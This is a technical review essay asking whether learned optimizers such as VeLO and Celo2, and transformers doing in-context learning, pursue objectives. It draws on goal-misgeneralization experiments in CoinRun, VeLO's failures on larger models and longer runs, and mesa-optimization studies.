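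*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's reference frame. The frame specifies where the system's boundary lies, which variables could be the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. The paper argues that each of these choices is arbitrary. For example, all behavior is optimal for a reward that is always zero, so behavior alone cannot identify one goal. Gradient descent illustrates the point about boundaries, because the update rule alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test, but the whole training program passes.

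In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They also think behavior is an inadequate guide because circumstances can hide what a system is able to do, as when the best poker player at the table loses. They propose a necessary condition for agency based on how a system processes information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules in response to what has happened. On their account, only Class III systems can be agents.

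Gradient descent belongs in Class I, even with a learning-rate schedule, because the definition allows a multiplier that varies with time. Momentum belongs in Class II because it works like a low-pass filter, a signal-smoothing circuit that the paper gives as an example of that class. VeLO is harder to classify because the result of this test, too, depends on where one draws the boundary. Its LSTMs keep changing the tiny networks that compute the updates, which suggests Class III, but the LSTMs and tiny networks together apply one fixed function with a memory, which suggests Class II.

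The observer's choice of boundary and goals matters less when comparing two systems than when judging one. An observer can test VeLO and Adam with the same boundary and goals. If VeLO adapted to reversed updates and Adam did not, that difference would be real even if another observer preferred a different definition of agency.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, defend behavioral tests that measure more than outcomes. They mainly discuss language-model agents, but one of their examples comes from simulated walking, where simple oscillators that ignored all sensor readings competed well with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Sensor noise made the trained controllers perform much worse, while the oscillators kept working. The original scores did not distinguish responding to the surroundings from following a fixed rhythm, and VeLO's late drop in loss is similarly ambiguous.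 *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that good performance becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a related limit, because it describes behavior only in the conditions tested. A utility function may predict a system's choices there only because it correlates with the system's real goal. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could distinguish the real goal from a correlate, since the real goal should still predict the system's choices when conditions change.

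## What do failures outside the training conditions show?

A learned optimizer lowers the loss under the conditions of its meta-training, which is consistent with nearly every account of what it might pursue. New conditions are more informative because the accounts predict different failures there. An optimizer that fails may be pursuing the objective it was selected for but lack the ability to reach it. It may be pursuing a different objective that coincided with the selected one during meta-training. Or it may be pursuing no objective and still applying a formula that suited its old conditions.

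### A wrong goal or a lost ability

The standard example of a wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the character still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but seems to use them for an objective other than the one it was trained on.

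A character that only runs right will still get many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, found that the trained agent got the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.5% of the time. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to seek the end wall, since the coin had always been beside it. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

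In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys, which had been a means to the reward, had apparently become an objective in itself.

The paper's formal test uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. On a small grid, a policy that always went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The test distinguishes pursuing a wrong goal from breaking down, but it does not distinguish a system with no objective, like the policy that memorized a route, from one that has the right objective but is too confused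 to act on it. For learned optimizers, we need to make that distinction too.

| Explanation | What it predicts in new conditions | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Right objective, missing ability | The rule lowers the loss where it has the means, and more time or better information helps | It ignores an easy way to avoid harm |
| Different objective | It reliably reaches some other outcome and returns to it after a disturbance | Its failures are erratic and lead nowhere in particular |
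| No objective | Its updates depend on how its inputs compare with those in meta-training, whether or not they help | It finds new ways to lower the loss when the usual ones stop working |

### Rules selected on short runs

Some failures need none of these explanations, because the rule does well on the score used to select it, but that score was a poor choice. The best-known case is short-horizon bias, in which rules selected on short runs take steps that are too small for long ones.

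A toy example with two weights illustrates the effect. In the steep direction, the loss has curvature 1 and its gradient has random noise with variance 1. The flat direction has curvature 0.001 and no noise. Each direction initially contributes 0.5 to the loss.

| Step size | Average loss after 10 steps | Average loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.559 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | 0.662 | 0.351 |

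The smaller step size does better at first because it damps the jitter, but it makes slow progress in the flat direction. A search that scored ten-step runs would select 0.2 over 0.5, even though 0.2 would do worse over 1,000 steps.

Wu and colleagues studied a similar problem with 1,000 directions. A schedule that chose the best step size and momentum for the next step alone ended with a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, while one tuned for the loss at step 250 ended at 4.25. The second schedule kept its steps large for the first 50 steps, while the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to shrink them. They also trained a network to classify handwritten digits, tuning the starting learning rate and the speed of its decay for runs of different lengths. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the schedule tuned for 100 steps as with the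 one tuned for 20,000.

The 100-step schedule is a formula with two tuned numbers, and it never evaluates the future, so it does not aim at low loss in the near future. Wu and colleagues also tested a program that does. During training, it repeatedly simulated the next five steps and adjusted the learning rate and momentum to lower the loss at the end of them. This program also cut the learning rate to almost zero, and training became very slow. A system that aims at low loss in the near future can therefore fail in the same way as a formula whose numbers were selected for achieving it.

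Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from failures caused by a badly chosen reward. A system trained on a badly chosen reward can behave in unwanted ways and still score well on that reward, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The 100-step schedule still does well after 100 steps, so its failure at 20,000 steps is not evidence of a wrong goal.

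A rule can also perform poorly even on its own meta-objective, because the search never found a good one. Metz and colleagues showed in 2018 that calculating the slope of the score over only part of a long run biases meta-training, and that these slopes can become enormous.

### Instability on new tasks

Many learned optimizers fail more severely, by diverging. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) reports that earlier learned optimizers did well on the problems used in meta-training but poorly on new architectures and longer runs. The paper's own optimizer matched hand-designed ones on four kinds of problem absent from its meta-training. On ImageNet, it kept up with the best tuned optimizers early in training, but its loss later rose. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* says divergence is a common problem in runs longer than those used in meta-training.

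The failures were also erratic. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) tested rules on new tasks at successive points in their meta-training. Within the same search, some rules switched back and forth between training the new model and diverging. In CoinRun, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues saw agents trained with different random seeds go to the same wrong destination. A rule that pursued a different objective should lead to a particular result. Rules that alternate between success and divergence look more like formulas close to the edge of the range in which they work.

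### VeLO on larger models and longer runs

VeLO's developers, Metz and colleagues, tested it on many tasks unlike those in its meta-training, and it often did well. For example, it matched a tuned Adam on a 200-million-parameter model that learned to play 46 Atari games. The developers also report its failures, which they define strictly as any result worse than a tuned hand-designed optimizer's.

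VeLO began to fall behind at around 500 million parameters, and few of its meta-training tasks had even 5% as many. In a series of image classifiers, it matched or beat a heavily tuned Adam on the smaller models but did clearly worse on the largest, which had 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO was unstable and made less progress per step than an untuned Adafactor, despite receiving four times as much data at each step.

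Metz and colleagues traced one such failure, on a smaller language model with 100 million parameters, to signals inside the model that kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them precisely enough. Many runs diverged, but a very weak weight decay made training stable. If VeLO had been pursuing larger weights, it would probably have offset such a weak pull toward smaller ones. The failure is better explained by a missing ability or a formula applied outside its range. Metz and colleagues think the signals probably grew because these runs were much larger than the ones in meta-training.

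Long runs caused a different problem. On a graph network that predicted the energies of crystals, VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than a tuned hand-designed optimizer did in 184,000. VeLO kept a large lead in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more, its results got worse, both in absolute terms and relative to the hand-designed optimizer.

This failure on longer runs counts against the view that VeLO competently pursues a low final loss. Extra steps need not do any harm, because an optimizer could train as it would in a shorter run and then make its remaining updates nearly zero. VeLO has the means to do this, since one of its outputs scales its steps. Stopping is among the simplest things an optimizer can do, so if VeLO pursues a low final loss but cannot tell when to stop, that objective explains less of its behavior. The result is easier to understand if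 VeLO has no objective, because its meta-training reached runs of 200,000 steps only late on, and nothing had shaped its updates for longer runs.

### Extending a finished run

People often continue training a model after the planned end of a run. VeLO needs to know the length of the run in advance, so its developers compared four ways of continuing past that length. They used 620 tasks, each trained for 20,000 steps in total and split in two at a random point that was halfway on average.

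| Method | VeLO's memory | Step count and announced length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple continuation | Kept | The count runs past the announced length | Worst on 52% of tasks |
| Full reset | Cleared | The count restarts, with the length of the second part | Second worst, often with a large spike in the loss |
| Step reset | Kept | The count restarts, with the length of the second part | Best of the four on 25% of tasks |
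| Longer length | Kept | The count continues, with the length of both parts together | Best of the four on 49% of tasks |

A single uninterrupted run beat even the longer-length method on 54% of tasks.

When VeLO simply kept running past the announced last step, the loss tended to climb slowly. This is weak evidence about VeLO's objective, even though it looks like the clearest failure. If VeLO pursued a low loss at the announced last step, no later update could affect that loss. The result counts only against the idea that VeLO always pursues a low current loss.

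The full reset is more revealing because VeLO receives the correct length of the new run. Its memory and step count are reset, but the model is already partly trained. The loss jumps, as it does when VeLO takes over from another optimizer, and then recovers slowly and incompletely. During meta-training, every run started from random weights, where large early changes do little harm because there is no training progress to undo.

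VeLO appears to make updates that suit the start of a run because its inputs resemble those at the start of a run. This behavior fits best with VeLO having no objective. The loss only partly recovered after the spike, so VeLO does not seem to have been trading a temporary rise for a better final loss. The spike does not look like success at some other objective either. VeLO may still have the intended objective but lack the ability to pursue it here, since the slow recovery could mean that it is correcting its mistake too late.

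The step reset did better than the full reset even though both restarted the step count, so VeLO's updates depend on its memory as well as the count. This doesn't require any understanding of the situation, since Adam's updates also depend on its running averages.

### The ant that stood still

The developers also used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, with a reward for moving to the right. None of VeLO's meta-training tasks involved reinforcement learning. With PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the ant learned to walk but earned much less reward than when Adam, at its default settings, replaced VeLO. With evolution strategies, VeLO trained the ant only to stand in place.

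The ant stood still both before and after training, so VeLO had failed to get the policy away from its starting behavior. Standing still could be mistaken for a goal, as running right was in CoinRun. Even an ant that skillfully held its position would not show that VeLO was pursuing stillness, because the policy's behavior is distinct from the optimizer's.

In *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) give reasons why learned optimizers do badly on such tasks. They recorded the gradients of an agent learning to move around a grid. Early in training, the gradient sizes clustered around two values. Halfway through, most were around 0.001, and by the end many were zero. The agent's learning targets are also noisy and biased, and they change as it learns. In reinforcement learning, a lower loss does not reliably mean better performance, so VeLO's loss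 inputs could be misleading as well as unfamiliar.

Lan and colleagues' own optimizer always divides one learned quantity by the square root of another, as Adam does. They meta-trained it on simple reinforcement-learning tasks, and it then worked on unseen, more complex tasks in Brax, the physics simulator the VeLO team had used. Their approach changed both the form of the update rule and the gradients used in meta-training. The result makes a mismatch between VeLO and its inputs a good explanation for VeLO's failure on the ant task, though it does not rule out that VeLO had the right objective and could not interpret the gradients.

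### Four industry workloads

In the independent test by Rezk and colleagues, VeLO's training loss after a fixed number of steps on ImageNet was 0.105, more than twice Adam's 0.047. Yet its validation loss was the lowest of the six optimizers, at 1.50 against 1.63 for the runner-up. Someone who saw only this workload might conclude that VeLO pursued low validation loss instead of the objective it was selected for.

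The pattern reversed on OGBG, a graph-network workload, where VeLO had the lowest training loss of the six and the highest validation loss. A stable preference for low validation loss should not reverse like this. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several workloads were in a range where lowering the training loss further makes validation results worse. VeLO may have done well on ImageNet validation loss because it lowered the training loss less.

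VeLO needed the shorter announced length to reach the training target on one workload, Criteo, which involves predicting clicks on advertisements. It took 6,088 seconds with that length, but with the full length it did not reach the target within the limit of 11,387 seconds. VeLO needed the full length on one other workload, OGBG, where it took 13,215 of the 14,859 seconds allowed.

The OGBG result fits a rule that pursues a low loss by the announced end of training. In a shorter run, such a rule has fewer steps to lower the loss, so it ends with a worse result. The Criteo result is harder to explain this way, because a longer run should not prevent the rule from reaching a lower loss. As with the crystal task, VeLO could have followed the schedule it uses for shorter runs and then stopped. A learned schedule that suits some workloads better than others explains both results, just as a fixed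 schedule would explain similar results for Adam.

### Rules that generalize further

Newer learned optimizers avoid many of these failures. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on 8-by-8-pixel images, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 then trained a language model about a million times as large as its meta-training tasks, and an image classifier for 50,000 steps. On Atari games, it performed about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score.

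Huang and colleagues changed where meta-training runs start. Ordinary meta-training starts every run from random weights, so it repeatedly covers the early steps, but errors accumulate over a run and failures tend to come late. Their method, ELO, stores the state of the model at the point where its loss was lowest, just before it diverged or stopped improving. Most later runs resume from a stored state. Early in meta-training, the learned rule imitates AdamW or Muon, because exposing an untrained rule to difficult late stages made meta-training unstable.

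The effect on a simple learned optimizer was large. The accuracy of one ImageNet classifier it trained rose from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. But Huang and colleagues report that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. On a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the hand-designed optimizer Muon reached the lowest loss.

Choi and colleagues went furthest beyond the length of their meta-training runs, which lasted 160 steps and trained networks with at most 8,450 parameters. Their learned rule then trained a 4.4-million-parameter version of the language model BERT for 250,000 steps. The model reached a validation loss of 3.54, compared with 3.74 using Adam with a constant learning rate. Adam did slightly better on a small GPT model. The largest test used BERT-Base, with the learned rule updating 85 million parameters and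 Adam updating the rest. The loss was 7.410, the same as with Adam alone. This is about twice the loss of the much smaller BERT, which suggests that neither optimizer trained the larger model well. The tie is therefore weak evidence of generalization.

### Generality from the design

Broad generalization is evidence against narrow proxies such as "subtract 1 from x", but it isn't evidence that a learned optimizer pursues a goal. A rule meta-trained only on tiny images that still lowers the loss of a language model can't be relying on a trick that works only for tiny images. However, gradient descent works on language models without any meta-training, because each new task supplies its own gradients. If generality were evidence of a goal, the evidence would be stronger for hand-designed rules than for learned ones.

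We can also see where much of the new generality comes from. Celo2 divides each block of updates by its typical size (the root mean square) and then multiplies it by a step size that the user sets:

change = −η · Δ / rms(Δ)

If the network outputs the updates 3 and 4, the formula turns them into −0.85η and −1.13η. Outputs of 0.003 and 0.004 give the same result, so the overall size of the network's updates can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without affecting training. On a language model with 30 million parameters, using this normalization both during meta-training and when running the rule lowered the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Adding it only after meta-training did not help.

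Normalization also prevents the rule from shrinking its steps as it nears a minimum. For a single weight, the formula always gives a change of exactly η in one direction or the other, so the weight cannot settle at the minimum until η is reduced. Celo2 uses a hand-written schedule to reduce it. Moudgil and colleagues say that an earlier version, Celo, failed on large tasks because it learned its schedule along with its update rule. They left learning a general schedule to future work.

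The strongest evidence that VeLO pursued a low final loss was that it adjusted its steps to the run length it was given and produced a sharp drop in loss at the end. Celo2's designers removed this kind of learned scheduling to make their rule generalize. Celo2 works in more conditions partly because people make the decisions that depend on when the run will end.

Choi and colleagues' comparison shows how much Celo2 relies on people to tune it for each task. They ran it on 12 tasks with its recommended settings and no per-task tuning. On average, it did 6.0% worse than Adam with fixed settings, while VeLO did 4.5% better. Choi and colleagues also built generality into their own rule. It only combines past gradients, with no negative weights and a limited overall scale, so it can't move in a direction unrelated to them.

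A comparison with Muon supports the same conclusion. Moudgil and colleagues tested a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon in only one part. Both optimizers used orthogonalization, which evens out the strength of an update across the different directions in a weight matrix, but Muon applied it to ordinary momentum and Celo2 applied it to the output of its learned network. In training a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final validation losses were nearly the same, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

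Better inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions that favor some solutions over others, therefore explains the recent results without assuming that the optimizers have a goal. More varied training, which for ELO meant more practice with the late stages of a run, also explains some of them. But varied training also corrects wrong goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A failure that disappears with more varied training could therefore have come from a wrong goal or from the lack of one.

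### An experiment to separate the explanations

The passable wall in CoinRun was a useful test because two explanations predicted different behavior there. The spike that appears when VeLO takes over a trained model could also be used to test between explanations.

Experimenters would collect many partly trained models and give VeLO the true number of remaining steps for each. They would train two copies of each model, one with VeLO's early steps at full size and one with those steps cut to a tenth. Some models would finish with a lower loss after the large steps, and others after the small ones. The experimenters would then pair each model from one group with a model from the other whose gradients and other inputs to VeLO were as similar as possible at the start, and compare what VeLO did with each.

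If VeLO has no objective, its early steps should be about the same size in both groups, because its inputs are about the same. If it has the right objective but can't recognize the situation in advance, it should start the same way but take smaller steps once they begin to do lasting damage. It should also do better when the damage builds up slowly enough to leave time to correct it. If it has a different objective, it should reach some other outcome in both groups, such as a particular size of weights, whatever happens to the loss. Moving the weights away from that outcome would show whether VeLO brings them back.

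If a learned optimizer took smaller steps when the loss rose, that would still not show that it had a goal, because a person can write that rule in one line. Experimenters could therefore rescale every update to a fixed length, as Celo2 does, so that shrinking the steps had no effect. A one-line rule would keep shrinking them anyway. A system that pursued a low loss and had other means available would use them, for example by reversing direction at every step so that its updates cancelled out.

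## Does a transformer run a learned optimizer on its prompt?

VeLO receives gradients of a loss that a separate program computes. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, may contain a learning rule that receives no such gradients. Even with its weights frozen, a transformer can improve at a task as it processes examples in a prompt. If it does this by fitting a small internal model to the examples, then the model, the loss and the optimizer must all be inside the transformer. That would make the transformer a better place than VeLO to look for a learned objective.

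### Learning from a prompt

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates in-context learning with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a large language model such as GPT-3 can complete with "dog". The prompt does not change the model's weights, so what the model learns from it does not carry over to the next prompt.

In-context learning has the same two loops as a learned optimizer. The outer loop is pretraining, which corresponds to meta-training because it adjusts the weights until predictions are good across many texts. In the inner loop, the frozen weights turn the examples in one prompt into predictions. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that from the outside such a model works like any learning algorithm, since it takes a training set and returns predictions for new inputs. Least squares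 also does this, but people devised it, while the transformer's method can come from optimization over many prompts.

Pretraining would favor such a method because each weight update comes after the model has made its prediction, so the model can use the details of a new prompt only while processing it. But a model can respond to a prompt without running anything like an optimizer. A program that plays Pong moves its paddle according to where the ball is, and few people would call that learning. Whether a transformer runs a learned optimizer depends on how it gets from the examples in the prompt to its answer.

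### One attention layer, one gradient step

A transformer represents its input as a series of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. An attention layer changes each token using information from the others. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, multiplies one token's query by another token's key to get a score, and uses the scores to weight the values. Standard attention also applies a function called softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention omits this step:

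new token = old token + P · Σ valueᵢ · (keyᵢ · query)

Training sets P and the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a particular choice of these weights makes the layer perform one step of gradient descent.

Suppose the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y when x = 3. Someone could fit the model y = wx to the examples by gradient descent on the loss

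L(w) = [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] / 4

At w = 0, the loss is 5 and the gradient is −5. A step of size 0.2 moves w to 1 and lowers the loss to 1.25. The prediction for x = 3 is then 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

We can give the same problem to a linear attention layer. Each token's key and query are both its x, its value is −y, and P is 0.1, the step size divided by the number of examples. The token for the question is (3, 0).

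| Example | Key × query | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The contributions add up to −30, and P turns this into −3. Changing the sign gives a prediction of 3, as before.

The layer also changes the examples. Their y values drop from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 2, which are the errors that remain after the gradient step. A second layer with the same weights starts from these errors and raises the prediction to 4.5, as a second gradient step would. Each layer performs one step, so the number of layers sets the number of steps. No layer computes the loss itself, which is 5 before the first step and 1.25 after it.

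### What small trained transformers compute

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples each. Apart from a difference in scale, its weights visibly matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave a layer with the same loss. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's errors grew just as gradient descent's did. The researchers also applied the layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both the layer and gradient descent quickly diverged, but when they multiplied every update by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps.

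The evidence for this one layer is as good as the evidence that one of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' optimizers had learned momentum. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also proves that, on suitable regression data, the best that one linear attention layer can do is take one gradient step. Like θ in the toy rule, the layer's step size reflects its training, because it suits the number of steps available.

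Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that these networks also transform the inputs between steps, multiplying them by (I − γXXᵀ), where X contains the example inputs and γ is a learned number. This makes the loss's curvature more even across directions. If the loss has curvatures of 1 and 3 in two directions, the transformation changes each curvature a to a(1 − γa)². With γ = 0.174, both become about 0.68, so a single step size can solve both directions. The toy rule could not transform its problem, so it had to compromise between the same two curvatures.

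Garg and colleagues studied a more ordinary transformer, with 12 layers and softmax attention. They trained it on prompts containing examples of random linear functions of 20 inputs. With 20 examples, just enough for least squares to find the function exactly, the transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02. With 40 examples, it was 0.0006. The transformer could not have done this by recalling functions from training, because even the closest of the 32 million it was trained on would typically have given an error of about 0.2.

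Another transformer, trained on functions that used only three of the 20 inputs, beat least squares and did about as well as Lasso, a hand-designed method for such functions. The learned method therefore depends on the problems used to select it, as the step size did in the toy example.

Good predictions do not show which method produced them. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a transformer's predictions with those of several textbook methods on problems with eight inputs. On data without noise, the 16-layer model matched least squares closely and a single gradient step much less closely. The method that matched best depended on the network's depth and the amount of noise. The paper also recovered the coefficients of the fitted function from the activity of the late layers, which suggests that the network builds an internal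 model of the function instead of just comparing the question with stored examples.

### From predicting sequences to learning from examples

All of these transformers were trained on prompts made of examples and answers, so their designers had set them the task of learning in context. Language models are not deliberately trained on such prompts. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments closer to the way language models are trained. The transformers in these experiments learned only to predict the next item of a sequence. In the simplest version, each item was a fixed matrix times the previous item, plus noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so a network could not memorize the matrix and had to estimate it from the sequence so far.

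The researchers proposed that the network does this by lowering an internal loss,

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₖ₊₁ − Φsₖ‖²

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the items and Φ is the network's current estimate of the matrix. Before it can do this, it needs pairs of neighboring items to learn from. The first layer turned out to provide them by copying each item into the token of the next one. A simple decoder could read the previous item from that layer's output almost perfectly. Later layers then came closer and closer to the right prediction.

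For a six-layer network with linear attention, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head reproduced almost everything that 3,200 weights did. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Networks with three and seven layers had almost the same errors as three and seven steps of the researchers' algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well rather than to imitate the networks. But different methods can have similar errors, and even if a decoder can read a quantity from a network, the network may not use that quantity to make its prediction.

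Later theory also limits the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition on the data under which next-item training makes a one-layer linear transformer perform gradient descent. When the data don't meet that condition, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

### Do large language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) present the main critique in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They accept that some transformer weights implement gradient descent on a given task, but argue that this offers little support for the claim that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights.

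Shen and colleagues point out that the 2022 construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, while LLaMA-7B's matrices are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so the matrices can be much less sparse. A better objection is that the construction divides the step size by the number of examples. In the worked example, with P fixed at 0.1, the step size is 0.2 with two examples and 0.4 with four. Shen and colleagues ask how a network with fixed weights would adjust to prompts of different lengths.

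They also point out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while the order of examples in a prompt strongly affects a language model's answers. This rules out exact batch gradient descent. However, most language models use a mask that lets each token draw only on earlier ones, and a masked version of the construction also depends on order. Suppose the first example becomes (1, 3), so no single w fits both. Two layers predict 4.95 in either order without a mask, but with one they predict 5.19 if (1, 3) comes first and 5.31 if it comes second.

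*Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. It reports that masked models are more sensitive to order than prefix models, in which the examples can all attend to one another, and suggests that the mask is the reason. But masking may not account for the whole effect. In Shen and colleagues' tests, in-context learning was also much more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time or in small groups.

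Their most direct experiment compared two ways of using the same examples. They either put the examples in LLaMA's prompt or trained the model on them by gradient descent and then left them out. The two methods led the model to favor different words. Gradient descent was also far less efficient:

| Task | Accuracy after training on 8 examples | Accuracy after training on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
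| Topics of news articles (AGNews) | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Commitment to a statement (CB) | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 0.36 | 0.65 |

LLaMA did about as well with a handful of examples in the prompt as it did after training on 512 examples. This is strong evidence that prompting does not amount to ordinary training of the whole model, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried to test for such a small model by training one matrix in a single layer, but they acknowledge that they could not search all the places where it might be. They conclude that the equivalence between learning from a prompt and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

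### Bayesian inference and faster methods

Shen and colleagues suggest that LLaMA may recognize a task from the examples and then rely on what it already knows. The Bayesian account of in-context learning makes this idea precise. In the form given by *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026), with w in place of its θ, the prediction is

p(y | x, examples) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | examples) dw

Here w is a possible task. The formula averages the predictions for all possible tasks, giving more weight to tasks that the examples make more probable. Two French words with their English equivalents make a translation list far more likely than most other kinds of text, which would explain why so few examples are enough.

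Gradient descent, Bayesian inference, and faster methods that use curvature can give different answers to the same prompt. The results for the original examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), are as follows.

| Method | Estimate of w | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two gradient steps of size 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Bayesian inference, if w and the noise both have variance 1 | 1.67 | 5 |
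| Least squares, or one step divided by the curvature (Newton's method) | 2 | 6 |

One prompt cannot show which method the transformer uses, since a gradient step of size ⅓ would also predict 5. But if the examples change to (2, 4) and (4, 8), the Bayesian prediction is 5.7 and the same gradient step gives 20, so researchers compare predictions over thousands of prompts.

Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformers came closer to the Bayesian predictions as they grew wider and deeper. This is compatible with the gradient account, because the Bayesian formula defines the best answer, not how a network computes it. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the networks in their 2023 experiments in both gradient and Bayesian terms. Gradient steps with curvature correction lead toward a least-squares solution with a penalty on large weights. With the right penalty, this is also the most probable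 solution under a Bayesian prior.

For language models, the Bayesian account is no better established than its rival. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses the best-known theoretical result, which applies to an ideal predictor trained on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. It doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2026) compared small transformers with exact Bayesian predictions, but on controlled problems where the right answer can be calculated.

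### Layers built to solve the problem

A newer line of work builds the inner optimizer into the network. DeltaNet, for example, takes one gradient step on a squared error each time a token arrives, and Titans adds momentum. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, go further with a layer that solves the whole least-squares problem at every token:

Φ = the matrix that minimizes ½ Σ ζᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + a penalty on large entries

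The kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of the tokens so far, and the factors ζᵢ let the layer gradually reduce the weight of older ones. The layer finds the solution with conjugate gradient, a standard numerical method. It can stop when the remaining error falls below a set tolerance, so harder problems get more steps. With this stopping rule, a trained model took about 9 steps on average and performed as well as it did with a fixed 30 steps.

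At one billion parameters, MesaNet modeled language slightly better than similar networks that take a single gradient step per token. On government reports, its perplexity was 9.80, compared with 9.88 for an improved DeltaNet and 9.69 for a standard transformer. The transformer recalled facts from the prompt much better, scoring 52.3 to MesaNet's 41.8. Solving a linear regression in each layer therefore helps with language, but it does not seem to capture everything standard attention does.

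MesaNet cannot show whether ordinary transformers learn to optimize, because people built its solver into it. It is still disputed whether language models learn to do so. *Context Collapse* (2026) presents both gradient descent and Bayesian inference as current explanations of in-context learning, and its examples of learned gradient descent come from regression tasks. The question is mostly settled for small transformers trained on such tasks. They can learn gradient descent, and with more layers they learn a faster algorithm.

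### Which objective would it be?

Training scores a transformer on its answer to the question, but if the transformer optimizes something in its prompt, the simplest candidate is a close fit to the examples. The error on the examples is like the training loss in Metz and colleagues' earlier experiments, and the error on the question is like the validation loss they used as the score. With noisy data, lowering one does not always lower the other. In the table above, the Bayesian estimate of 1.67 leaves a loss of 0.14 on the examples, although w = 2 would bring it to zero. A transformer that approaches the Bayesian answer on noisy data is therefore not simply minimizing its error on the examples.

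Another candidate objective is accurate next-token prediction, which is what pretraining scores. Von Oswald and colleagues' 2023 study includes a test that distinguishes this from doing the task in the prompt. They gave transformers trained only on sequences regression problems written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The transformers improved with more examples but did worse than they could have, because they treated every pair of neighbors as an example. They correctly learned to predict y₁ from x₁, but they also treated x₂ as something to predict from y₁, even though x₂ was random.

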